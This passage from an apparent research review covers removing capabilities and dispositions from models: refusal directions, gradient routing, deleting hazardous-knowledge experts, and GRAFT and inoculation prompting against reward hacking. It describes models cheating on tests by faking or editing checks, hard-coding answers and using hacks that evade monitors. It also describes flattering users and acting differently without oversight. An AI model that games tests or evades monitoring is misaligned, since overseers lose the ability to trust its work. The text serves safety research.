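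Shared components are a more serious problem when they are the ones a developer would delete. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) describes earlier work in which intervening on about 5% of a model's neurons, called "safety neurons", restored 90% of its safety behaviour. These neurons overlapped significantly with the ones that matter for helpfulness, but their activation patterns differed between the two behaviours. If two behaviours use the same neurons and differ only in how those neurons activate, a developer can't remove one behaviour by deleting neurons without also damaging the other.

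### The direction and the disposition

Later work makes it doubtful that a single direction is the disposition to refuse, even if it controls refusal well. *Minionese* (2026) summarises a 2025 result by Wollschläger and colleagues that families of directions can control refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including refusing to help with crimes, saying that a task is impossible, and asking for missing information. The directions typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

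Yet steering along any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often a model refused. Stronger steering made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for instance by citing a policy or asking for clarification. Removing the direction for safety refusals left many refusals of other kinds. For example, models still refused about 30–50% of incomplete or impossible requests.

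The parallel rise in harmless refusals matters most here. A disposition covers a range of situations, so it includes the difference between the requests that a model refuses and those it doesn't. A direction includes no such difference. If v has length 1 and h(s) is the activation on prompt s, the amount of refusal signal is

r(s) = h(s) · v

and steering changes it to r(s) + α, the same shift for every prompt. A model that refuses only dangerous requests and one that refuses everything could have exactly the same v. They would differ in r, which depends on all the processing that comes before. The direction is therefore a handle on the disposition. Turning a radiator's valve by hand will heat a room, but it doesn't follow that the thermostat's setting is in the valve.

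Persona vectors support the same conclusion. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted them early in pretraining, before the model had any training as an assistant, and found that many could still steer the finished assistant. A model needs some representation of flattery and villainy to predict text written by flatterers and villains, even if it never acts that way itself. The toxic persona feature was likewise available in GPT-4o before anyone fine-tuned the model on bad advice. The fine-tuning changed how active the feature was on ordinary questions.

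Failing to find a direction for a trait is also poor evidence that the model doesn't represent it, because the usual extraction method needs the model to display the trait when asked. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found traits for which this method failed, but a vector from a related fine-tuned model worked on the original. So the original model already represented these traits, and the method only lacked the examples needed to find them.

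A handle can still be useful. Preventative steering works without anyone knowing where a trait comes from, and a developer can use a rise along a direction as a warning before behaviour changes. But deleting v would do little for a developer who wants to remove a model's disposition to refuse political questions and keep its refusals of dangerous ones, because both kinds of refusal may depend on v. It would be better to target whatever makes r(s) high on political prompts in particular. In Frank's models, that processing begins after the model has detected the topic and continues through heads in many later layers. Some of those heads may also contribute to the refusals the developer wants to keep.

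## Can training confine a capability to a removable part?

In a trained model, the components that produce one skill often support others too, because ordinary training does not push skills into separate components. Gradient routing concentrates the unwanted capability in a chosen part of the network during training, so that the developer can delete that part afterwards.

### Masking the backward pass

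Each training step has two halves. In the forward pass, the network computes an output and its loss. In the backward pass, a gradient signal travels back from the loss, through each unit u to the units v that feed into it. Cloud and colleagues change only the backward pass. With G(v) for the signal that arrives at v, their rule is

G(v) = Σ α(v, u) · G(u) · ∂u/∂v

where the sum runs over the units u that v feeds directly, and G is 1 at the loss itself. The developer chooses the multipliers α for each training example. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks the signal on that connection, and a negative α reverses it, so that the weights behind it move in the direction that makes the prediction worse.

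Blocking gradients doesn't change the forward pass, so the whole network still contributes to the answer. Suppose a network's output is a + b, where a and b are weights that both start at 0.2, and the right output is 1, so the network starts 0.6 too low. If an ordinary training step moves each weight by half the error, both reach 0.5. If the developer blocks the gradient to a, only b moves, and after several steps it approaches 0.8 while a stays at 0.2. Both networks now give the right output, but deleting b leaves an output of 0.5 in the ordinary network and only 0.2 in the routed one.

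Cloud and colleagues call the full procedure "expand, route, ablate". They tried it on a language model with 28 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. They wanted to make the model bad at stories that mention trees, forests or woodland, which made up a fifth of the data.

1. **Expand.** They added 64 new neurons to each of five layers.
2. **Route.** They trained the model from scratch. On words typical of tree stories, they weakened or reversed the gradients to the original neurons in those layers. The word "tree" got the strongest treatment, "bird" a milder one because it also appears in other stories, and "the" none.
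3. **Ablate.** They deleted the new neurons, then trained the model for a few steps on 64 ordinary stories to repair the damage.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that masks the gradients of weights instead of activations. Masking the gradient of a neuron's activation also stops it from reaching earlier weights through that neuron, including weights that the developer wants to train. The weights that carry the neuron's output onwards can still learn from the unwanted text. Shilov and colleagues therefore compute all the gradients as usual and discard the unwanted ones just before the update. They divide the network into forget parameters, which they will delete, and retain parameters, which they will keep.

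| Training text | Forward pass | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Whole network | Forget only |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All |
| Labelled as wanted | Forget parameters switched off | Retain only |

The last row gives the retain parameters practice at working alone, which should reduce the damage when the forget parameters go.

### Why a few labels might be enough

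A developer who could correctly label every unwanted text could leave those texts out of the training data. This method, data filtering, is the usual baseline and removes a subject very thoroughly. But nobody can label trillions of words without mistakes, and a filtered model learns from whatever the filter misses.

Absorption is the main reason to expect gradient routing to work better when some of the relevant text is unlabelled. Cloud and colleagues suggest that routing a few labelled examples creates features in the removable part that also predict much of the unlabelled text of the same kind, so little error remains for the rest of the network to learn from.

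The example with two weights shows how this could work. Once b is 0.8 and a is 0.2, an unlabelled example of the same kind produces no error, so a doesn't change even though nothing blocks its gradient. But if the unlabelled example had come first, both weights would have moved to 0.5, and deleting b would have left half of what the network had learned.

Absorption also requires the removable part to be active on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues compared their method, gradient routing, with DEMix, which in this test had one block per layer for labelled tree stories and another for everything else. Only the general block runs on an unlabelled tree story, so that block has to learn about trees. When some tree stories were unlabelled, deleting the tree block made the model better at tree stories. In those cases, gradient routing removed more of the model's ability with tree stories than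 data filtering did, but it also made the model worse at other stories, especially when it routed more text. When every tree story was labelled, filtering was the most effective at preventing retraining from restoring the ability.

In another test, they routed a single token, " California", to one dimension of a model's activations. Other tokens they had not routed, including Oregon, Colorado and Texas, also became closely aligned with that dimension. *Selective modularity*, the 2025 research plan, lists understanding and using absorption among its most promising directions.

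Shilov and colleagues measured how much unlabelled text gets past the routing. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove the Spanish. The removable part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After ablation, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen all the English but only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. So

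leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition. With this training method, leakage stayed at or below about 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. It also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, though that range is small.

Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly. They gave a trained model text with no masks and measured the size of the gradient relative to the size of the weights, |∇θ| / |θ|, in each part. Spanish text mainly updated the forget parameters, as expected under absorption, and English text mainly updated the retain parameters. However, the retain parameters got updates of nearly the same size from Spanish as from English, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage. They suggest that the direction of an update matters as well as its size. Because this model was trained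 with perfect labels, the measurements show which parameters new Spanish text updates once Spanish is already localized, but not whether it would become localized if many labels were missing.

Gradient routing had a similar advantage over filtering on more realistic data. Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters on general text and four specialist subjects, and labelled only half the data. With gradient routing, the model predicted text on the removed subjects about as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training (a compute ratio of 0.60). With filtering, the figure was 85%. The researchers attribute the difference to absorption but say they haven't tested this explanation directly.

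The missing labels in these experiments were mostly random, which probably makes absorption easier. A real classifier would tend to miss unusual examples, such as a dangerous method in the middle of a cookery blog, and these resemble the labelled ones least. Roland and colleagues list such errors among their open questions.

### From twenty words to five billion parameters

Cloud and colleagues also tried to remove virology from a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed only 20 tokens, including "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons damaged the whole model, and performance fell more on ordinary web text than on virology. Brief training on web text repaired most of the damage. They then retrained the model on two virology examples.

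| Text | Rise in loss after deletion | Rise in loss after repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| Virology, without the 20 routed tokens | 1.638 | 0.171 |
| Ordinary web text | 1.939 | 0.032 |

A rise of 0.182 means the model gives the correct token about 17% less probability on average, and a rise of 0.032 means about 3% less. The middle row shows that the method did more than make the 20 chosen tokens less likely.

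A critic pointed out that this comparison was uneven, because the model had many different examples from which to recover its general ability but only two virology examples, repeated. The researchers agreed and retrained the model on its original mixture of data, which contained some virology. Its loss on web text then returned almost to normal, while its loss on virology stayed about 0.1 higher than before, an effect about half as large as the first test had suggested.

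Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment is stronger evidence. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, so they contained natural mistakes. For comparison, they trained models on filtered text. A weak filter left out the biology articles, and a strict one also left out medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. At any level of performance on general subjects, the routed model was worse at biology than either filtered model, as intended. Its general performance matched that of an ordinary model trained with about 5–6% less computation.

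They then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles, and recorded how much biology text it needed to match an ordinary model. RMU, in the first row, scrambles a finished model's activations on unwanted text.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Gradient routing | 92 million |

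Part of the routed model's resistance might come from its being slightly worse at everything. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with less-trained filtered models that had the same general loss, its recovery was similar to the weakly filtered model's. That is still a good result, because the weakly filtered model never trained on articles labelled as biology.

Roland and colleagues went further in scale and in the number of subjects. Their network has a core that is always on and a small module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language. The output of each layer is

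core(h) + m₁ · module₁(h) + … + m₄ · module₄(h)

where h is the layer's input and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. On virology text, the virology module always learns, and in the 800-million-parameter model the shared weights learn too, but only about half the time. Letting them learn more often would make the complete model better at virology but leave more behind after deletion.

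The researchers trained this model on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each subject. With complete labels, it roughly matched five separate filtered models, one for each combination of subjects tested, using a fifth of the training compute. The removal persisted after fine-tuning on about half a million tokens from a deleted subject. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, routing removed subjects about as well as filtering. With both methods, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subjects, but they still did better on those subjects than smaller models, since they learn more from the rest of the data. Each result at 2 billion parameters and above comes from a single run.

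A simpler method did about as well as gradient routing in most of these tests. Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text alone, froze it, and then trained a separate adapter for each subject. Deleting an adapter removes its subject because the original weights were never trained on it. Gradient routing did clearly better only when labels were missing or when several subjects had to be active at once, since combining adapters made performance worse. So confining a well-labelled subject may not require gradient routing. Neither method has yet been shown to keep subjects separate through the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

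### Moving knowledge in a finished model

These methods all act while a model first learns a subject. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026), Jin, Ma and colleagues instead try to move hazardous knowledge that a model already has. They use mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many blocks called experts and a router that sends each token to a few of them. This makes an expert a convenient part to add or delete.

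In each layer, the researchers find the eight experts that the model uses most for hazardous text relative to general text. They copy these experts and weaken the originals. They then train the model further, sending hazardous text to the copies and updating only the copies and the router on it. They turn the copies off while training the other experts on general text. Finally, they delete the copies and use RMU to suppress any remaining hazardous knowledge.

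One of the three models tested was Qwen3.5, which has 35 billion parameters. The test, WMDP-Bio, consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, and guessing would score 25%.

| Version of Qwen3.5 | Score on WMDP-Bio |
|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% |
| Copies deleted | 62.9% |
| RMU alone, on the original | 41.6% |
| Copies deleted, then RMU | 32.4% |
| Copies deleted, then RMU, then copies restored | 80.8% |

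The copies do contain something specific. In another model, Intern-S2, deleting them lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of random experts left it at about 79%. But deletion alone removed only about a third of Qwen3.5's score above chance, and RMU removed much of the rest.

Jin and colleagues interpret the last row as evidence that the copies store the hazardous knowledge. That interpretation seems too strong, because the model without the copies still scored 62.9% before RMU. RMU changed experts in only three early layers. Restoring the copies may let hazardous text bypass those experts and reach knowledge still present in later layers.

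For the headline result, the researchers fine-tuned models on 250 million tokens of general instructions, without the life-science material. A version of Qwen3.5 treated only with RMU, which they had tuned separately, went from 44.1% back up to 78.3%, while their own model rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. To get this result, however, they restored the copies before fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards, so that the copies could absorb any hazardous knowledge that returned. When they fine-tuned the model without the copies, it reached 63.0%, still well below 78.3%. Someone who downloads the public version won't have the copies, so 63.0% is the better guide to what would happen after an open release.

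### How close were the neighbours?

Cloud and colleagues expected entanglement to be the main obstacle to confining a capability. Their handwritten digits are an extreme case because they all consist of similar strokes. Their split autoencoder had a code of 32 numbers, and they routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of it and 5 to 9 to the other. They then trained a new decoder to rebuild all ten digits from the second half alone. The penalty in the table discourages large numbers in the code.

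| How the code was learned | Decoder's error on 0–4 | Decoder's error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| From 5–9 only, no penalty | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| From 5–9 only, with a penalty | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| From all digits, with a penalty, no routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| From all digits, with a penalty and routing | 0.32 | 0.08 |

The last row shows the successful split, and the first shows the network that could encode digits it had never seen. Routing didn't produce a split without the penalty. The penalty presumably works by discouraging features that the network doesn't need for its own digits. Cloud and colleagues call the separation "unnatural" for this task. When they split the classes of a photograph classifier in a similar way, its accuracy fell significantly.

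The word "entanglement" covers two different problems. The first, addressed in *Learn to be Unlearned* (2026), is that a model spreads what it learns from one text over many weights, which also hold information from other texts. The paper sorts the training texts into groups by meaning and uses gradient routing with separate blocks of weights. This kind of entanglement may be an accident of training that better routing could prevent. The second problem is that two tasks may need the same knowledge. Cloud and colleagues note that much of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology. A model can't lose that knowledge and still have it for other uses, however its weights are arranged.

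We would therefore expect removal to cost more when the model has to keep something closely related. The studies differ a good deal in how close that was:

| Removed | Closest material kept | Effect on what was kept |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish stories | English stories | Somewhat worse, like stopping a filtered model at about 80% of its training |
| Biology articles | Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment | Worse than with the weak filter, better than with the strict one |
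| Virology papers | General web text and scientific papers | Little change on average |
| Hazardous biology, in Qwen3.5 | Exam questions in ten biology and health subjects | Score fell from 86.9% to 66.9% |

The virology result looks the most encouraging, but an average over all general text could hide a large loss in ordinary biology. Jin and colleagues scored the nearby subjects separately and found that Qwen3.5's score fell by 20 percentage points in biology and health, and by less than 3 in all other subjects. After fine-tuning, its score on the nearby subjects recovered only to 72.8%.

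It may be possible to preserve knowledge of nearby subjects, but perhaps only with a less lasting removal. When Jin and colleagues applied RMU to Intern-S2 without deleting any experts, the model kept 85.8% on nearby subjects, compared with 68.2% after the full procedure. But fine-tuning restored its hazardous knowledge almost completely, from 33.3% to 81.0%, compared with a recovery to 55.0% after the full procedure. If the model can relearn the hazardous material easily because it still knows the biology around it, a lasting removal may require some loss in nearby subjects.

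Some of the damage is harder to predict from the subject, and a developer who checked only computer science would have missed the following example. In Gemma 4, deleting the experts for hazardous cybersecurity lowered the scores on both that subject and school mathematics problems by 9.5 percentage points. The mathematics score mostly recovered with fine-tuning, so the deletion may have disrupted how the model reached its answers without destroying the skill.

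Entanglement is thus an obstacle, but when the subjects are far apart it is a smaller one than "hard" might suggest. None of these experiments varied the distance between subjects with the model and method held fixed, so they can't show how quickly the problem worsens as the subjects get closer.

### A topic or a skill?

Most of these studies measure a capability by how well the model predicts text on a subject. Predicting a virology paper takes vocabulary, facts, familiarity with how papers are written and perhaps some reasoning, and the loss combines all of these into one number. Roland and colleagues found that deleting a module mainly raised the loss on a small set of tokens specific to its subject, which suggests that the model lost terms and facts more than ways of thinking. In the Wikipedia model, the loss rose more evenly across biology text. This is evidence against a purely superficial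 removal, but it doesn't show that the model lost a skill. Shilov and colleagues say that their models are too small for meaningful results on tests of dangerous capabilities. WMDP-Bio tests whether a model can answer questions, but those questions mainly test knowledge.

One way to separate knowledge from skill would be to put the missing facts in the prompt. Researchers have found that filtered models can use dangerous information supplied this way, and Shilov and colleagues expect the same of their routed models. If a page of virology restores a model's performance, training removed the facts but left the ability to use them.

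Spanish and Lisp come closer to being skills. Writing a story in Spanish takes grammar as well as vocabulary. But the English stories had the same plots, so the model could lose only the ability to write in Spanish and keep its storytelling ability. The general data for the Lisp experiment likewise included code in other programming languages, so the model could keep most of its programming ability. In both cases, the removable part holds what is specific to the target and the shared skill stays in the core, as with an agent that loses the ability to detect red tiles but can still find a path to blue ones.

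That would be enough if the danger lay in specialist knowledge, as it may with viruses, but not if it came from skill at planning or persuasion, because those skills are useful for nearly every subject. Gradient routing also needs at least some labelled examples, and text that teaches these skills is hard to label. A classifier can pick out an article about biology, but it's much less clear which parts of a novel, a chess commentary or a bug report teach a model to plan.

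## Can training confine a disposition to a removable part?

Behaviour is often easier to label than the text that teaches a skill. Many people could say whether a model cheated on a test, for example. Cloud and colleagues also expected dispositions to be easier to target during training than capabilities. They did not test this directly, but their closest experiment used a small agent with two destinations, Diamond and Ghost.

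### Diamond and Ghost

The agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid on which Diamond and Ghost appear at random. An episode ends when the agent reaches either of them, or after 32 moves. The researchers want it to go to Diamond and never to Ghost, but each destination is under oversight only with probability p. If the agent ends on a square without oversight, the reward can depend only on whether it reached either one, not on which one it reached. The agent's input shows which squares are under oversight, so the agent can learn to behave differently there. At p = 10%, neither destination is under oversight in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of grids.

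An obvious reward is −1 for reaching Ghost under oversight and +1 for any other arrival. An agent trained on this reward learned to go to Ghost whenever Ghost was nearer and there was no oversight. Cloud and colleagues also tried discarding every episode with an unknown ending. Below 40% oversight, the resulting agent never learned to take the shortest path to Diamond, however long it trained.

For gradient routing, the reward was 1 for reaching *either* destination, so it did not discourage reaching Ghost. The labels affected only which parts of the network learned from an episode and which way the gate moved.

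| Known ending | What learns |
|---|---|
| Diamond | The Diamond module, and the gate moves towards it |
| Ghost | The Ghost module, and the gate moves towards it |
| One of the two, but not which | Both modules and the gate, as in ordinary training |

After training, they fixed the gate at 1, which cuts out the Ghost module. With 5% oversight, the resulting agent did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much oversight. With 10%, it learned three to four times faster than an agent trained on an idealised sample of a tenth as many episodes, all with known endings.

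The idealised agent eventually did better, though. The agent without its Ghost module hardly ever headed for Ghost, but walked straight onto it if it lay on the shortest path to Diamond.

### A preference or a sense of direction?

The two modules share only a final linear layer, which turns their mixed output into moves. The Ghost module therefore has to work out where Ghost is without help from the Diamond module, and deleting it probably removes a navigation skill as well as a preference. The Diamond module may also have learned some of that skill, because at 10% oversight about nine in ten arrivals at Ghost had no label and so updated both modules. The agent's behaviour after the deletion doesn't show whether it did.

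The remaining fault looks more like a missing skill than a leftover preference. To avoid Ghost, an agent has to notice it and plan a detour. Training didn't teach this, because it rewarded reaching Ghost as much as reaching Diamond, and deleting the tendency to go to Ghost doesn't create a tendency to avoid it. If the deletion also removed the agent's only means of detecting Ghost, it made the detour harder to learn.

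### How GRAFT works

Ward and colleagues adapted the idea to language models in a method called GRAFT, short for Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning. They assume that the reward pays for the intended behaviour and also for some form of reward hacking. A monitor flags certain hacks but always misses others. This is harsher than leaving out labels at random, because a model can learn what the monitor misses. GRAFT has five steps:

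1. The developer freezes the model and adds two small sets of neurons to every layer, the retain adapter and the forget adapter. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the two together added about 0.7% to its size.
2. With both adapters on, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and the reward function scores them.
3. The monitor checks the answers. Unflagged answers update both adapters. Flagged answers update only the forget adapter, at double strength.
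4. At each training step, the model also works on "anchor" tasks with the forget adapter off, and only the retain adapter learns from these.
5. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

Leaving aside some scaling, the updates are

retain update = (unflagged answers) + 0 × (flagged answers) + (anchor tasks)

forget update = (unflagged answers) + 2 × (flagged answers)

The monitor never changes the reward, so a hack it misses gets no more reward than one it flags. The doubling also keeps training from favoring hacks the monitor misses. A flagged answer trains only one adapter, while an unflagged answer trains two. Without the doubling, training would reinforce flagged hacks less strongly, and the monitor would act as a mild penalty.

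Ward and colleagues also protect the retain adapter by scoring answers against the average reward of the unflagged answers only. This kind of reinforcement learning normally uses the average of all answers to the same prompt. Suppose the model writes four answers. Two flagged hacks and an honest solution each earn 1, and an honest failure earns 0. Against the average of all four, 0.75, the honest solution scores +0.25 and the failure −0.75, so the retain adapter would learn mostly from the failure. Against the unflagged average, 0.5, the two scores are +0.5 and −0.5.

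The design of the adapters also matters. LoRA, the most common kind, adds a matrix to each of the model's weight matrices. With two adapters, the weights become W + Δ₁ + Δ₂, and the loss depends only on the sum. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ could be any matrices, training on an unflagged answer would change both in the same way. Real LoRA adapters are more restricted, but they still separated the two behaviours less well in tests, so GRAFT uses separate neurons instead.

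### A puzzle with an editable test

The main experiment used Countdown, a number game. One puzzle is to make 98 from 44, 19 and 35, using each number once (adding them works). The model returns one file with its solution and another with the test that checks it. It earns full reward if the solution passes the test it returned, so it can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by deleting the check that each number appears once, or by swapping in an easier puzzle. The monitor detects only the first method.

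Ward and colleagues started from a version of Qwen3-8B that already used all three tricks and cheated in 4.7% of its answers. It didn't have to learn how to cheat during reinforcement learning, so a rise in cheating is mostly a change in disposition.

| Version of the model | Answers that cheat |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Penalty for flagged answers | About 26%, by deleting the check |
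| Two adapters without routing, one deleted | About 22% |
| GRAFT, forget adapter still on | Up to 38%, by faking the test |
| GRAFT, forget adapter deleted | 1.6% |

In a version of the game where cheating was impossible, the GRAFT model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the starting model, matching the best of the other methods. The GRAFT results are averages over eight training runs, while the results for the other methods are averages over three.

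The penalised model is worrying because it cheated 28% of the time without ever faking a test. A developer who knew only about fake tests would have thought it honest and, judging by the reward and the monitor's flags, would have picked it.

### Is a banana indeed yellow?

Ward and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, with 135 million parameters, on six toy tasks. In one, the model earns 1 point for naming the colour of an object and 0.1 for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor detects all of these words except "indeed", so a model penalised for flagged answers learns to use "indeed", for example by replying that a banana is indeed yellow. In other tasks the hack is to flatter the user or to copy out a list without sorting it. Half the prompts in every task offer no reward for hacking, and they differ from the rest in a way the model can learn.

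Penalising the flagged answers, or leaving them out of training, produced models that hacked almost entirely in ways the monitor missed. The complete GRAFT model used both detectable and undetectable hacks, apparently without learning to distinguish them. After its removable part was deleted, it hacked less than models trained with any other method tested, and on average it still did the intended tasks better than the untrained model. The advantage shrank when the monitor also missed hacks at random, but GRAFT often cut hacking considerably even when only a tenth of the detectable hacks were flagged. However, it often did worse on the intended task than a model trained with penalties.

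These hacks are nearly pure dispositions, since any language model can write "indeed". GRAFT couldn't have removed that ability, because the original weights stay frozen and deleting an adapter can remove only what training added. If the starting model can already do something dangerous, GRAFT can stop further training from making it do so more often, but the ability remains.

### What the forget adapter learned

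The forget adapter might have learned either one trick for Countdown or a general tendency to cheat. To find out which, Ward and colleagues tested the Countdown model on two sets of programming problems, using prompts that closely resembled the Countdown ones.

| Version of the model | Cheats on LeetCode problems | Cheats on HumanEval problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11.5% | 1.4% |
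| GRAFT, forget adapter on | 39.6% | 8.7% |
| GRAFT, forget adapter deleted | 9.9% | 1.2% |

On HumanEval the model mostly faked the test, as it had in Countdown. On LeetCode it usually wrote the expected answer to the visible test into its program. That was impossible in Countdown, where there is one puzzle and no hidden tests, so the adapter had learned something broader than a habit of overwriting a file. But the runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15 points around the 39.6%.

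The researchers also tried five prompts that looked less like the training ones. With four of them, the model's rate of cheating was within about 2 points of the starting model's. With the fifth, which showed the tests but didn't let the model edit them, it still hard-coded 40.6% of its answers, compared with 12.3% for the starting model. The disposition in the adapter therefore covers new kinds of cheating but only a narrow range of prompts. A developer who tested the model with one of the first four prompts would have concluded that it had no general tendency to remove.

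With the same four prompts, deleting the forget adapter lowered the model's scores on the programming itself by 3 to 7 points. The adapter must have held some useful skill as well, which is unsurprising because it learns from every unflagged answer, including the honest ones.

The 9.9% figure for LeetCode may overstate how well the method works, because the anchor tasks were also LeetCode problems, in a form that left no room for cheating, so the retain adapter had been trained to solve them honestly. But the same retain adapter was on when the model cheated 39.6% of the time, so the gap between the two figures comes from the forget adapter. A model trained only on the anchor tasks solved more of both sets of problems than the GRAFT model did, without cheating more than the starting model, though it improved only slightly at Countdown. If a developer has a version of the target task that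 leaves no room for cheating, training on that is simpler and probably better.

### Removal without practice

The anchor tasks are meant to prevent the distribution shift that Cloud and colleagues expected after a disposition is deleted. Training without them therefore tests that prediction directly.

The prediction held in three of the six toy tasks. Without anchors, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of them and below the untrained model's in the third. Hacking stayed rare, so the disposition hadn't come back, but the model no longer worked properly.

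In Countdown, by contrast, anchors made no significant difference. The model scored 77.8% on the task and cheated in 0.4% of its answers without them, and scored 79.2% and cheated in 1.6% with them. Ward and colleagues suspect that longer training would make anchors essential there too. That is plausible, because a longer run gives the retain and forget adapters more time to become dependent on each other, and the Countdown runs lasted 200 steps, while the toy runs lasted 500 to 2,000. The larger frozen model may also have helped, because it could already play Countdown fairly well without either adapter.

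An anchor task free of hacks may be hard to find in practice. In the toy experiments, the researchers used the original task as its own anchor and penalised flagged answers, so the monitor again affected the reward for a fifth of the samples. The penalties failed to eliminate hacking in five of the six tasks, even when half the samples came from the anchors. In another version, the researchers drew the anchors only from prompts that offered no reward for hacking. The final model then didn't hack at all, even with 16 ordinary samples for every anchor sample. But these anchors alone often taught the intended task, so it isn't clear how much the rest of the training contributed.

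### Why undetected hacks might stay out

GRAFT removes hacks the monitor never flags, which is puzzling because these hacks earn full reward and update the retain adapter just as honest answers do. Ward and colleagues suggest three possible reasons.

The first explanation is that the model rarely tries the undetected hacks. Once it can earn full reward by faking the test, it has little to gain from deleting a check, and in Countdown the undetected hacks never became common. This can't be the whole explanation, because in some toy tasks the model produced undetectable hacks throughout training.

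The forget adapter may also weaken what the retain adapter learns from such a hack. Suppose the model hacks with probability p and otherwise answers honestly. When training rewards a hack, the update towards hacking is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.95 when p = 0.05 but 0.1 when p = 0.9. If the forget adapter has already made every kind of hack likely, rewarding an undetected hack changes the retain adapter very little. Ward and colleagues call this inoculation.

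The third candidate is absorption, but the evidence for it here is weak. In exploratory runs, gradient size didn't clearly differ between the adapters.

All three depend on the flagged hacks having enough in common with the unflagged ones, or being rewarding enough to displace them. When neither is true, GRAFT fails. One toy task involves sums and rewards the same four words as the banana task, but its monitor catches only "indeed". Before training, about four-fifths of the hacks contained "indeed". When the researchers had the monitor catch the other three words and miss "indeed", the final model hacked about 60% of the time. GRAFT kept working in two other tasks, where the monitor still caught a substantial share of the hacks after a swap.

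Routing can also fail because the model cheats too often. In a harder version of the sorting task, the prompts didn't make clear whether copying the list would be rewarded. The model copied the list every time, so it never produced a sorted list for training to reinforce. A penalty did slightly better there because it makes honest attempts worth more. Developers with several monitors could use some for penalties and others for routing.

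### Asking for the bad behaviour

A much simpler method is inoculation prompting, in which an instruction asks for the unwanted behaviour during training only. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a base model on programs that passed one visible test by hard-coding the answer. When the training prompts asked for hard-coding, the model later wrote correct programs more often than one trained with ordinary prompts. With two of the four instructions they tried, it also did better than before training, although every training example hard-coded the answer, presumably because it had learned how to lay out a program and follow a request.

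Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper with the same main title, give an example with harmless traits. They trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction saying that the model always speaks Spanish. Without the instruction, the model answered in English, still in capital letters.

How well the method works depends on the instruction. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions which brought out more of the behaviour before training usually prevented more of it afterwards. But when they used a maths task to train out agreement with wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, while the same sentence beginning with "Respond" worked much less well. A developer also has to know what to ask for. Mallen notes in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general instructions seem to be enough in reinforcement learning,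 but fine-tuning on fixed examples needs quite specific ones.

It is doubtful that any of this *confines* a disposition. Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious and evil. The model behaved well by default, but the system prompt "You are evil" easily brought back the bad behaviour. More surprisingly, "You write insecure code" also brought it back to some degree, and even prompts about *secure* code had an effect. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained this way also misbehave under some harmless system prompts. The training has left a prompt-dependent disposition in the weights, and the developer has removed one of its triggers, so the disposition is masked, in the sense used for fragile glasses.

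Part of inoculation prompting's apparent success may be an artefact of changing the prompt between training and testing. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke argue from seven experiments that researchers can misread results if they ignore this change. A model that always trains with one fixed instruction may tie everything it learns to that instruction, including good behaviour. But this can't explain all of the success, because Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as one about avoiding a certain programming language, worked much less well.

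Removing a tendency to agree doesn't teach a model to disagree well, either. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that models trained with inoculation prompting rarely both corrected a user's false claim and gave the right answer. These models resemble the agent that no longer seeks Ghost but can't walk around it.

Developers use inoculation prompting anyway. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites Anthropic's reports of using it to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but says it gives only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Results on Countdown are mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduced the game used to test GRAFT, models given the instruction cheated almost every time during training but almost never after it was removed. In Ward and colleagues' experiment, the method reduced cheating without eliminating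 it, and the model solved fewer puzzles than with GRAFT. That may be because a model that cheats on nearly every prompt gets little practice at solving puzzles honestly. When half the prompts made cheating impossible, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT.

### An adapter in place of the instruction

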